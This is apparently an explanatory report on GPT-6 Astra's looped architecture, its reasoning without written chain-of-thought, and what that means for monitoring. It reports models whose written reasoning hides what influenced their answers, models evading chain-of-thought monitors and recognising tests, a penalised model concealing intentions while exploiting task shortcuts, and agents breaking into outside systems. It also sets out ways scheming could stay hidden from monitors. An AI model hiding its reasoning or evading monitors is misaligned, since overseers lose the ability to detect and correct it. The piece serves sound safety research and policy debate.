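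Pachocki's statement gives an upper limit on total depth but not the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 100 layers (OpenAI has not published the real number), Astra could run up to 200 layers in sequence for each token. It might run 100 layers twice, run 50 layers four times, or have 200 separate layers and no loops.

A doubling since GPT-4 would not be unusual. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and Sheffield and colleagues expect ordinary scaling to double depth every three to four years. Their approximate formula, with the same width and text length as in the earlier example, gives 17,200 operations for 200 layers, barely above the highest figure they found for an open model with an ordinary chain-of-thought. The true depth could be greater if Astra's loops share space in the KV cache, but Pachocki did not say whether they do.

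### What Astra can do without writing

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on competition mathematics problems that it had to answer without chain-of-thought. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. OpenAI reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had limited time for the tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

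Subramani avoided this problem in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* by writing new questions. One group asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the person a certain city's airport is named after. Subramani made these questions harder by describing the city less and less directly. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens on every attempt.

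| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani concludes that Astra can often link four or five facts in this way when some of them are fairly obscure, while Sol can link two or three. He ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each, and Astra never did worse than Sol. The prompts were not a systematic sample, and both models failed completely at a code-breaking puzzle. He also notes that Astra fails some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon in mathematics doesn't apply to every kind of problem.

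*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 benchmarks from an existing suite called Think Fast. Astra scored at least as high as GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 33 of them. The average gain was 19.5 percentage points, but it varied a great deal:

| Score without chain-of-thought (%) | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from examples) | 28 | 92 |
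| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| N-hop lookup (following a chain of up to ten references) | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3 | 15 |

Astra scored 98% or higher on ten benchmarks in the suite, too well for the usual calculation to give a reliable time horizon. The fitted curve put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

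In the comments, one critic objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail such tasks, and preferred to say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. On the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the horizons vary too widely for a single figure to summarize them well, from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for looking for sabotage in another model's actions. Their middle value is only about 4 minutes, which suggests a lower overall figure, though it leaves out the benchmarks that were easiest for Astra.

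Even so, the improvement surprised the people who track it. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same group had forecast from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The group also found that meaningless text helps Astra. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition mathematics problem raised its score by 12 points, to almost 90%. The models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 gained nothing from writing rows of dots. Astra can apparently use the extra positions for computation that the numbers don't reveal.

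Understanding AI quotes another independent test, which found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without chain-of-thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of the tasks, its odds would be 0.25 and Astra's would be 2.15, which is a success rate of 68%. If Fable 5.1 solved half the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. The ratio of the two UK AISI horizons also happens to be 8.6, but that compares Astra with Sol.

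### What a monitor can learn from its text

OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability with tests from its 2025 paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Astra performs a task, and a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tasks, as in the tests on DiffusionGemma, the monitor has to identify the solution method or tell whether a change to the prompt, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In others, it has to judge whether Astra did something undesirable, such as cheating on a programming problem.

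The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate) by the share of innocent cases that it clears (the true negative rate):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Understanding AI quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. A monitor given only the chain-of-thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some of them are empty. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these tests, had already found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor.

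Short chains explain only part of the gap. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three kinds of task but remained on two, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's opinion. On those two, the change to the prompt influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain-of-thought seemed independent of the change. This is arguably worse than a short chain, because a reader has no obvious sign that something is missing.

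Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions and final answers alone. OpenAI considers part of this a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint, but attributes other parts to flaws in the tests. A monitor that saw everything, including the chain-of-thought, still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured CoT controllability, which it treats as an early warning. Its concern is that models that can deliberately reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored could look more aligned in safety tests than they are. The test pairs ordinary benchmark questions with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Longer chains are harder to control, so a fair comparison needs chains of similar length. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9%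 of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In its own version of the test, UK AISI found 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

In one example, the models were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning about a physics problem. All three got the right answer, but only Astra followed the instruction. In another, they were told to think about anything except a history question while answering it. Astra described a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. It evidently did not need the text to find the answer, which suggests that its controllability and its no-CoT capability are connected, because a model can vary its text more freely when its answer doesn't depend on it.

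UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed in style than earlier models' reasoning, with more unclear phrases. None of these tests shows that Astra tries to hide anything in ordinary use. In separate tests, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra sometimes succeeded, but that there was no evidence that it hid reasoning in unrelated text.

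GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. According to its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The new version also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, which means recognising when it was being tested. This makes the other results harder to interpret, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The two versions performed similarly on most alignment tests.

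### Stronger models or deeper ones

Raschka doubts that looping caused Astra's shorter reasoning. As with Koi-4B's shorter answers, the reason may be that a better model makes fewer mistakes. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and that few people would call Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring:

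- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the line between them and the reasoning that OpenAI tries to leave unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pre-training makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

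Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher whom the company has since dismissed, also blamed a jump in intelligence. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he ruled out architectural changes and training that directly targeted the chain-of-thought.

General ability probably explains part of the change, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Subramani says no-CoT time horizons had been doubling about once a year. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, or about three years of progress in one step. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general abilities alone would have given it a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. Possible contamination weakens this argument, but it can't explain the results on Subramani's new questions.

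Astra's lead over its rivals also depends on whether the models are allowed to write out their reasoning. Raschka notes that Astra comes first on an independent index of coding tasks, but not by a wide margin. Its advantage without written reasoning is much larger, at 8.6-fold in odds. If intelligence alone explained that advantage, a rival nearly as strong on ordinary tests should be nearly as strong without written reasoning. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two companies train their models differently and coding is only one kind of ability.

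Subramani leans towards looping as a cause because it offers a specific mechanism. Suppose a model must retrieve one fact to look up another, and it retrieves the first in its late layers. If the second is stored in early layers, an ordinary model can reach it only by writing a token and starting another forward pass. A looped model can go through the early layers again, carrying the first fact in its hidden state. In this kind of task, a second pass might help more than one would expect from doubling the depth. But no one has shown that Astra works this way, and whether repeating layers differs from using an equal number of separate layers is a separate question.

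Looping also can't easily explain all of the findings. It could let Astra solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, and so write less, but it doesn't explain why a long chain-of-thought would give reasons unrelated to what influenced the answer. Changes in training are a more plausible explanation for that. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests, for instance, that Astra's pre-training data may include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains-of-thought. It also notes that OpenAI had previously reported that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, yet controllability has now risen sharply. Some other part of the training must have changed or outweighed the effect of reinforcement learning.

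The system card's comparison of chains with similar lengths shows that short chains account for much of the lost monitorability. But both sides agree that Astra writes short chains and disagree about why, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

The cleanest test would be to run Astra with different numbers of loops, as Ladhak and colleagues did with Koi-4B. If using one loop sharply lowered Astra's scores without written reasoning but barely changed its scores with it, looping would be the likely cause. If Astra doesn't work properly with one loop, OpenAI could instead train an unlooped counterpart on the same data until it matched Astra on ordinary benchmarks, then compare how much reasoning each model writes and how well each scores without writing any. If the counterpart wrote just as little and scored just as well without written reasoning, Raschka would be right.

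The comparison would have to use fully trained models. Raschka describes an experiment with the full-bandwidth transformer, which passes a vector to the next position alongside each token. In a base model with a billion parameters, this design shortened the written reasoning on competition problems without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

Outsiders could also make progress if developers disclosed how deep their models are. A rival model without loops that matched Astra's no-CoT scores would show that those scores don't require looping. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same loop count and depth as GPT-6 Astra, its greater ability to evade monitoring must come from something else.

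## Why developers might adopt or avoid latent reasoning

OpenAI reportedly limited looping in Astra to keep the model's reasoning legible, so its staff presumably thought more looping would have benefits. Other developers face the same choice, and the benefits and obstacles differ considerably between looping and continuous thoughts.

### What developers could gain

Looping reduces the memory a model's weights need. A model with 200 separate layers and a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights. With 100 layers that each run twice, it would need about 500, so it could run on fewer chips. Understanding AI suggests that such a model might reason nearly as well as the 200-layer one. But the computation per token stays the same, and the KV cache usually doesn't shrink.

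A model that does more work on each token may also write fewer of them. If a 100-layer model needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, it makes 100,000 passes through a layer. Running each token through the layers twice, or using two loops, would reduce that total only if the model then needed fewer than 500 tokens. It would make 80,000 passes with 400 tokens and 120,000 with 600. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, Scott Alexander describes a balance between the quality of each token and the number of tokens a user can afford. He guesses that OpenAI found the best balance at two to four loops.

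Developers might also raise the loop count after training to offer a stronger version of a model without storing new weights. Current looped models gain little from running more loops than they were trained with. But Koi-4B's developers added loops late in training with little extra compute, so the next version of a model could loop more without a completely new training run.

In theory, continuous thoughts have an advantage over written ones because they keep information that a token discards. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which came out of the research group Aether before Astra's release, lists this first among six reasons to expect neuralese. It also gives the counterargument that tokens may already capture the distinctions that matter, and that a clean token lets the early layers specialise in processing new input. Another reason it lists is that a model with hidden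 recurrence can do everything a written chain can do, and can use hidden steps wherever they take less compute. This is true of what such a model could compute, but training may not find the right weights.

The most practical of the six considerations is how developers divide their compute between pre-training and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. They used to use about 100 times as much for pre-training. The announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply that the model used equal amounts for each. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its attempts one position at a time anyway, so a design that can't process positions in parallel is at less of a disadvantage there than in pre-training.

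### What stands in the way

The internet contains a great deal of text in which people explain their reasoning, and a model learns from it to do the same. No comparable dataset of reasoning in vectors exists. This is a serious problem for continuous thoughts, which a model has to learn after or alongside ordinary pre-training, but it hardly affects looped models, which train on ordinary text and still predict tokens.

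Parallel training also separates the two designs, because only loops can process every position in a training text at once.

Both designs lengthen each training step. Developers rarely train a model for more than six months, which is enough time for about 1.58 million steps at 10 seconds each, or half as many at 20 seconds each. They can compensate by processing more text in each step, but above a certain batch size the extra text brings much less improvement.

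Extra loops also bring diminishing returns. Alexander asked Anthropic's model Fable how much a model would gain from doubling its number of layers, measured in generations such as GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fable estimated about 0.25 generations for new layers and 0.03 for loops. This is only a model's guess, and the scaling law from Schwethelm and colleagues is more favourable to loops, with a second pass worth about 38% of a new block.

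Developers also read a model's written reasoning to find out why it ignored an instruction, and some train models on written reasoning about safety rules. A commenter on *13 Arguments* says that a model can review its own written solution, insert a correction and continue from there. Developers could then train on the improved version, which would be much harder if the reasoning consisted of vectors. Looping threatens these uses less because the model still writes out reasoning, although it may write less.

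| Obstacle | Looping | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training teaches written reasoning | Hardly | Yes |
| Positions can't train in parallel | No | Yes |
| Training steps take longer | Yes | Yes |
| Extra steps bring diminishing returns | Yes | Yes, in the small models tested |
| Developers lose readable reasoning | In part | Yes, for every step replaced |

A developer who wants some latent reasoning now would therefore choose looping.

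### How the forecasts have fared

*13 Arguments* cited the lack of any recurrent language model that worked at scale as evidence against a transition. It also expected that a successful design would have to differ drastically from current models. If the reports about Astra are right, looped models have worked at scale with a fairly small change to the transformer, which refutes both points. They still hold for continuous thoughts.

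By the post's definition, though, Astra doesn't use neuralese. The definition requires more than 10,000 heavy operations in sequence, such as matrix multiplications, without readable text in between. At the post's count of five per layer, a model would need over 2,000 layers to qualify. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, then by Pachocki's statement Astra has at most 200 layers, or about 1,000 operations.

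*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, has its leading AI company adopt "neuralese recurrence" in 2027 as a step toward AIs that escape human monitoring. Critics said the scenario misled readers by using a hypothetical technology. Astra made the idea look much less far-fetched before 2027 arrived. But the scenario's models reason in vectors over long stretches, while Astra returns to text after a limited number of layers. Alexander explains that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, partly because models learn to reason from human text. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have released a frontier model like the scenario's, so the forecast has come true only in part.

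Some researchers were alarmed anyway. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Astra reportedly uses only two loops, so this makes most sense as a worry about later models. Once one company profits from two loops, its rivals have a reason to try more.

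### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have said publicly whether its frontier models loop.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company's interpretability team fears that reading models' text will therefore catch fewer problems, and now treats methods that inspect internal activations as more urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic found stronger covert capabilities in the model but did not think they invalidated its safety argument. If Mythos 5.2 has no loops, its improvement would support Pachocki's view that better models need less text regardless of their design.

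The chain-of-thought of Argon, Google's newest flagship model, is readable by default, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which summarises Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The model can often evade a monitor when it has a reason to, but doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. One would hope to see this drop in a model that still needs to reason in text. Google DeepMind researchers also proposed opaque serial depth and tested DiffusionGemma's monitorability, so the company has at least studied the issue closely.

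### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compared larger models that reasoned briefly with smaller ones that reasoned at length. A smaller model could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more total compute.

Suppose the larger model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens. The smaller one uses 40 billion and needs 5,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter, the larger model needs 200 trillion operations and the smaller one 400 trillion. The developer pays twice as much for computation and gives a monitor five times as much text to read. (These numbers are invented, and the real ratio depends on the models and the task.)

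A developer could also run a looped model with fewer loops and let it write more reasoning instead. But this works only on tasks that the weaker version can solve at all. On the hardest tasks, where a new flagship model is most valuable, there may be no smaller model that matches it.

Competition makes the cost harder to bear, because a company that pays double for each answer while its rivals don't will have to charge more or earn less. *13 Arguments* suggests that companies probably wouldn't pay for long if neuralese models were much more capable. This pressure is one reason to seek an industry-wide commitment.

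### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had been pushing for such a commitment when the company fired them around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that called attention to the value of readable reasoning.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with that person to disappear. The company fired them a week later.

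The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. It told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside research organisation, although talking to METR was part of his job. It told Balesni that he had spoken too much to safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of The Information's article about Astra. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns about monitorability.

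OpenAI disputes this. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

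In their open letter, the three fired researchers wrote that companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* quotes an internal memo in which a research manager fully endorsed the letter's recommendations.

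If Pachocki is right that better pre-training alone makes models harder to monitor, companies could break the letter's rule without changing their architecture. To comply, they would have to stop improving their models or first find another way to supervise them. Supporters might reply that the rule is meant to force that choice. Companies would also need to agree on how to measure a decrease in monitorability, and Astra's results varied between kinds of test.

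### Disclosure and industry norms

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends gathering information before imposing restrictions. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include internal prototypes, because a design is easier to abandon at that stage. Outside evaluators could verify the figures without seeing the designs, because they could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims.

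Companies would also compare gains in capability without written chain-of-thought (no-CoT) with gains in overall capability. A new design that raised no-CoT capability much more than expected from past trends would deserve attention, even if its depth looked ordinary. Companies would also run stress tests, in which researchers prompt or fine-tune a model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. They would publish how they weigh performance against monitorability, and roughly how much compute and how many researchers they devote to designs that allow more latent reasoning.

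Redwood Research concedes that its plan would reveal some intellectual property, which companies are wary of doing. When Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access much like that of its own employees, it excluded "model architectures" as too likely to leak. Depth also doesn't always reflect hidden communication between models, such as when agents share parts of their KV caches. A company could disclose everything and still build a model nobody can monitor, although others would at least know about it.

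The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026. The Forum asks developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It also asks them to publish monitorability results and to consider rejecting changes that slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible.

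The preference applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override it. Developers adopt looping because it makes a model better or cheaper, so all else isn't equal. OpenAI could also argue that Astra complies, since it still has to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough. Astra came out seven months after the brief, which suggests that such a loose norm constrains companies very little.

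### Law

A law could bind every company that sells in a country, so none would lose customers by complying. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize. They begin with that year's incidents, in which agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Understanding AI notes that much of what investigators know about the attack on Hugging Face comes from the agents' written reasoning.

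Deciding what to prohibit is difficult. A limit on depth might cover a large ordinary transformer but miss a shallower one with a misleading chain-of-thought. A requirement to write out reasoning could become unnecessary if interpretability methods improve. A national law would also leave developers in other countries free to continue.

Political support is uncertain too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Wang says she and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose a slowdown.

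### Training for monitorability

Developers could try to train models to write more informative reasoning, most obviously by penalising bad thoughts. When OpenAI tested this in 2025, the model learned to conceal its intentions and kept exploiting shortcuts in its tasks, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against training chains-of-thought to "look nice". It also stops short of recommending that companies publish them, since publication could create pressure to clean them up.

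A more promising method might be to reward a model when a monitor correctly works out something the developer already knows, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer. The model would then gain nothing by leaving the hint out. But the reward would affect its hidden steps only indirectly, and the model could learn to mention hints only in situations that resemble its training. Researchers could check for the second problem by testing the model on influences it had never had to report.

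## Whether scheming must still appear in visible text

Much of the worry about latent reasoning comes from a simple argument: a model that schemes has to plan, and people can read its plans. The argument has four premises:

- Effective scheming takes long serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before.
- In a standard transformer, long serial reasoning has to pass through written text.
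- The text shows what the model intends.
- A person or an automated monitor reads the text in time to act.

Latent designs mainly cast doubt on the premise that the model needs text. But the argument fails if any of its four premises is false, and the other three are open to doubt even for an ordinary transformer.

### Models that have to write and models that tend to

Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model would need to write out its reasoning to do the sophisticated planning that the most severe risks involve. Such planning requires working memory, they argue, and a transformer's only working memory for long chains of steps is its chain-of-thought. By default, people can understand this text because the model learned to use words from human writing. Korbak and colleagues call this combination of needing to write and being understandable the "externalized reasoning property".

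A model may write out its reasoning because it needs to or only because it usually does. It may be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but if it writes out the steps for 17 + 5, it probably does so from habit. The distinction matters for scheming because a model with something to hide could leave out only the steps it doesn't need to write.

Real cases rarely show whether a model needed to write out its reasoning or just happened to. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how often they needed to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a more informative test, which uses tasks that a model can do well only if it reasons in text. Researchers look for prompts that let the model keep doing well while hiding the signs a monitor is looking for. In the 2025 tests they cite, models struggled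 to do both. These results may not carry over to Astra, which controls its written reasoning far better than earlier models did.

If a model needs to write to complete a task, some of its reasoning has to appear in text, but the incriminating part may not have to. A model might need to write out its work to prepare a company's tax return, but not to decide to misstate one figure.

The part that has to appear may also be very short. In the cafeteria problem, the model only needs to write "3". Someone who saw just that token wouldn't know what it counted, but the model could look up the rest in the keys and values it had stored for earlier tokens.

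### What each design does to the need for text

Suppose that working out a plot takes 1,000 layers of processing, a figure Scott Alexander uses for illustration. A model with 100 layers has to write something at least nine times along the way. If it runs its layers twice for each token, it has to write at least four times, and if it runs them ten times, it can work out the plot without writing anything along the way.

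A few loops reduce the need to reason in text but don't remove it. Even with many loops, each written token still ends the hidden chain, so a long enough line of reasoning would have to pass through text. But this limit is of little use once the hidden depth exceeds what scheming requires. If the loops share space in the KV cache, there is no fixed limit, because hidden chains can continue past the written tokens.

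A model doesn't need to write out the reasoning it does in continuous thoughts. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes these thoughts as part of one extended forward pass, because the model continues without turning them into words. A model that reasoned this way throughout a task could produce no text before its answer.

Existing versions are far from that. With six thoughts, Coconut makes seven passes through the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers. That puts 84 layers in sequence, fewer than a single pass through a 100-layer model. But each added thought lengthens the hidden chain by another pass.

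Even if a latent-reasoning model also writes text, its scheming may not appear there. The full-bandwidth transformer passes on a vector alongside each token, so a reader would see an ordinary chain-of-thought while the longest chain of reasoning ran through the vectors.

Translating the vectors wouldn't necessarily reveal the intent either. *Reflections on Neuralese* discusses an earlier method that interprets a vector by predicting the situation that gave rise to it. Suppose a user asks for secure code, and one model intends to write it while another intends to deceive the user. The method could give the two models' vectors the same meaning because both arose from the same request.

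When a model reasons in sentence vectors, its reasoning has to pass through readable text only if the model decodes each vector into a sentence, re-encodes that sentence, and continues from the new vector.

Even when all of a model's reasoning passes through text, training can stop the words from revealing that reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that describes its hidden state in a long block of text, reconstructs the state from that text, and continues. If training rewards accurate reconstruction, the words may become an arbitrary code for the state, so Sheffield and colleagues would count the whole process as hidden. The decoder in Meta's Large Concept Model is less likely to develop such a code because it learned mainly from translation and stays fixed while the main model trains.

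Diffusion models such as LLaDA pass only tokens and blanks from one draft to the next, so scheming that spans several drafts must still pass through visible text. But the drafts may not explain much about how the model reached its answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* distinguishes between understanding a snapshot of a model's state and understanding how the model got from one snapshot to the next. A chain-of-thought often helps with both because it reads like an argument. Drafts mainly help with the snapshots, since any token can change in any pass.

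Sheffield and colleagues also suspect that drafts will be harder to read than a chain-of-thought. They considered a stricter rule limiting how much text a model may produce in one pass. A single sentence seemed fine to them, and 10,000 tokens seemed concerning. DiffusionGemma's 256 tokens fall between the two.

DiffusionGemma also passes vectors from draft to draft, so whether scheming could stay hidden depends on whether people can read those vectors. They are fairly easy to interpret, partly because the design pulls them towards the embeddings of real tokens, but a future model might not be designed that way.

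| Design | When long reasoning has to become readable | Effect on the need for text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | At every token | None |
| A few loops | At every token, after somewhat more hidden work | Weakens it |
| Many loops | At every token, after much more hidden work | Weakens it, perhaps until it no longer matters |
| Loops that share cache space | At no fixed point | Removes it |
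| Continuous thoughts for a whole task | At the answer | Removes it |
| Sentence vectors, re-encoded from text | At every sentence | Weakens it slightly |
| Sentence vectors, used directly | At no fixed point, unless the vectors are readable | Removes it, unless the vectors are readable |
| Diffusion with tokens only | At every draft | Leaves it in place, but the text may explain less |
| Diffusion with tokens and vectors | At every canvas, or at every draft if the vectors are readable | Weakens it |

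An ordinary transformer can also do long reasoning without text, depending on the system around it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model with a permanent memory made of vectors. In each task, the model could read an item from memory, reason a little further and store the result, so its number of layers would no longer limit how much hidden reasoning went into that item. Memories and messages between agents don't have this effect if they are ordinary text.

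Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with low opaque serial depth, if trained on the outputs of a model with high depth, might inherit some of its dangers, including skills it could not have learned by itself. They suggest that companies disclose this kind of training.

### Looping 100 layers or building 200

In Alexander's rough account, OpenAI defends Astra by comparing it to ordinary models with more layers. The largest version of GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody complained that the extra layers let the model think for longer between tokens. On this argument, looping 100 layers twice hides no more computation than building 200 separate ones, and outsiders can't rule out that a competitor has just built an ordinary model as deep as Astra.

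As a comparison of two models with equal depth, this is right. If anything, the looped model should be slightly less capable of complex hidden reasoning, because it has half as many distinct layers. (The possible exception is a task that benefits from using the early layers again, such as looking up one fact with the help of another.)

But loops are far easier to add than layers. A developer who wants 400 ordinary layers instead of 200 has to store about twice as many weights and do about twice as much computation throughout pre-training, and the depth is then fixed. A developer who uses loops can do most of the training with a low loop count and raise it later, as Koi-4B's developers did. Huginn also worked with twice the average number of loops used in its training. A company under pressure from a rival could therefore make a looped model deeper much sooner than it could build a deeper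 ordinary one.

Past training runs give some reason to doubt that companies will use hundreds of loops. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, but larger runs since then, such as Ouro's and Loopie's, used four or fewer. But researchers have not published tests of high loop counts in frontier models, and better training methods could make more loops worthwhile.

Some critics care less about the exact number than about the precedent. Hashim reports that they see any step that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they want a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance.

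People on opposite sides of this dispute co-wrote the same warning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the most alarmed critics of Astra's reported design, was also a co-author. The paper recommended that developers consider monitorability when they decide what to train and release. For example, it suggested that a company weigh whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain-of-thought, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. OpenAI can reply that Astra still has a chain-of-thought that monitors can use. But the paper gave no limit on depth, so it doesn't establish how many loops are too many.

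### How much hidden reasoning scheming takes

A limit on depth would be most useful if researchers knew how much hidden reasoning a model needs to scheme effectively, but nobody has measured this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that planning needs depth. They cite a 1987 result about Markov decision processes, which are problems that involve choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. If widely held conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve all of these problems. This suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

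But that result concerns the hardest cases, and a real plan may be much easier. Planning in chess is difficult in general, yet a player who has memorised an opening can make the first ten moves with little thought. A language model's training data describes many plans, and the model might be able to adapt one.

Some harmful actions need hardly any planning. As people trust AI systems with more important tasks, a single bad decision can do more damage. For example, an agent that manages a hospital's records could do great harm by deleting them. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to require difficult reasoning, especially risks that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they treat this as an open question.

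Proposals differ widely on how much a model can compute without writing and still count as reasoning mainly in text. One sets the limit at 100,000 sequential operations. By the same method of counting, a forward pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow about 250 such passes. Critics think a few hundred layers might already be too many.

A rough calculation based on no-CoT time horizons suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in one set of sabotage tests. The calculation extrapolates from uncertain data, and extra loops may well have a smaller effect than extra layers.

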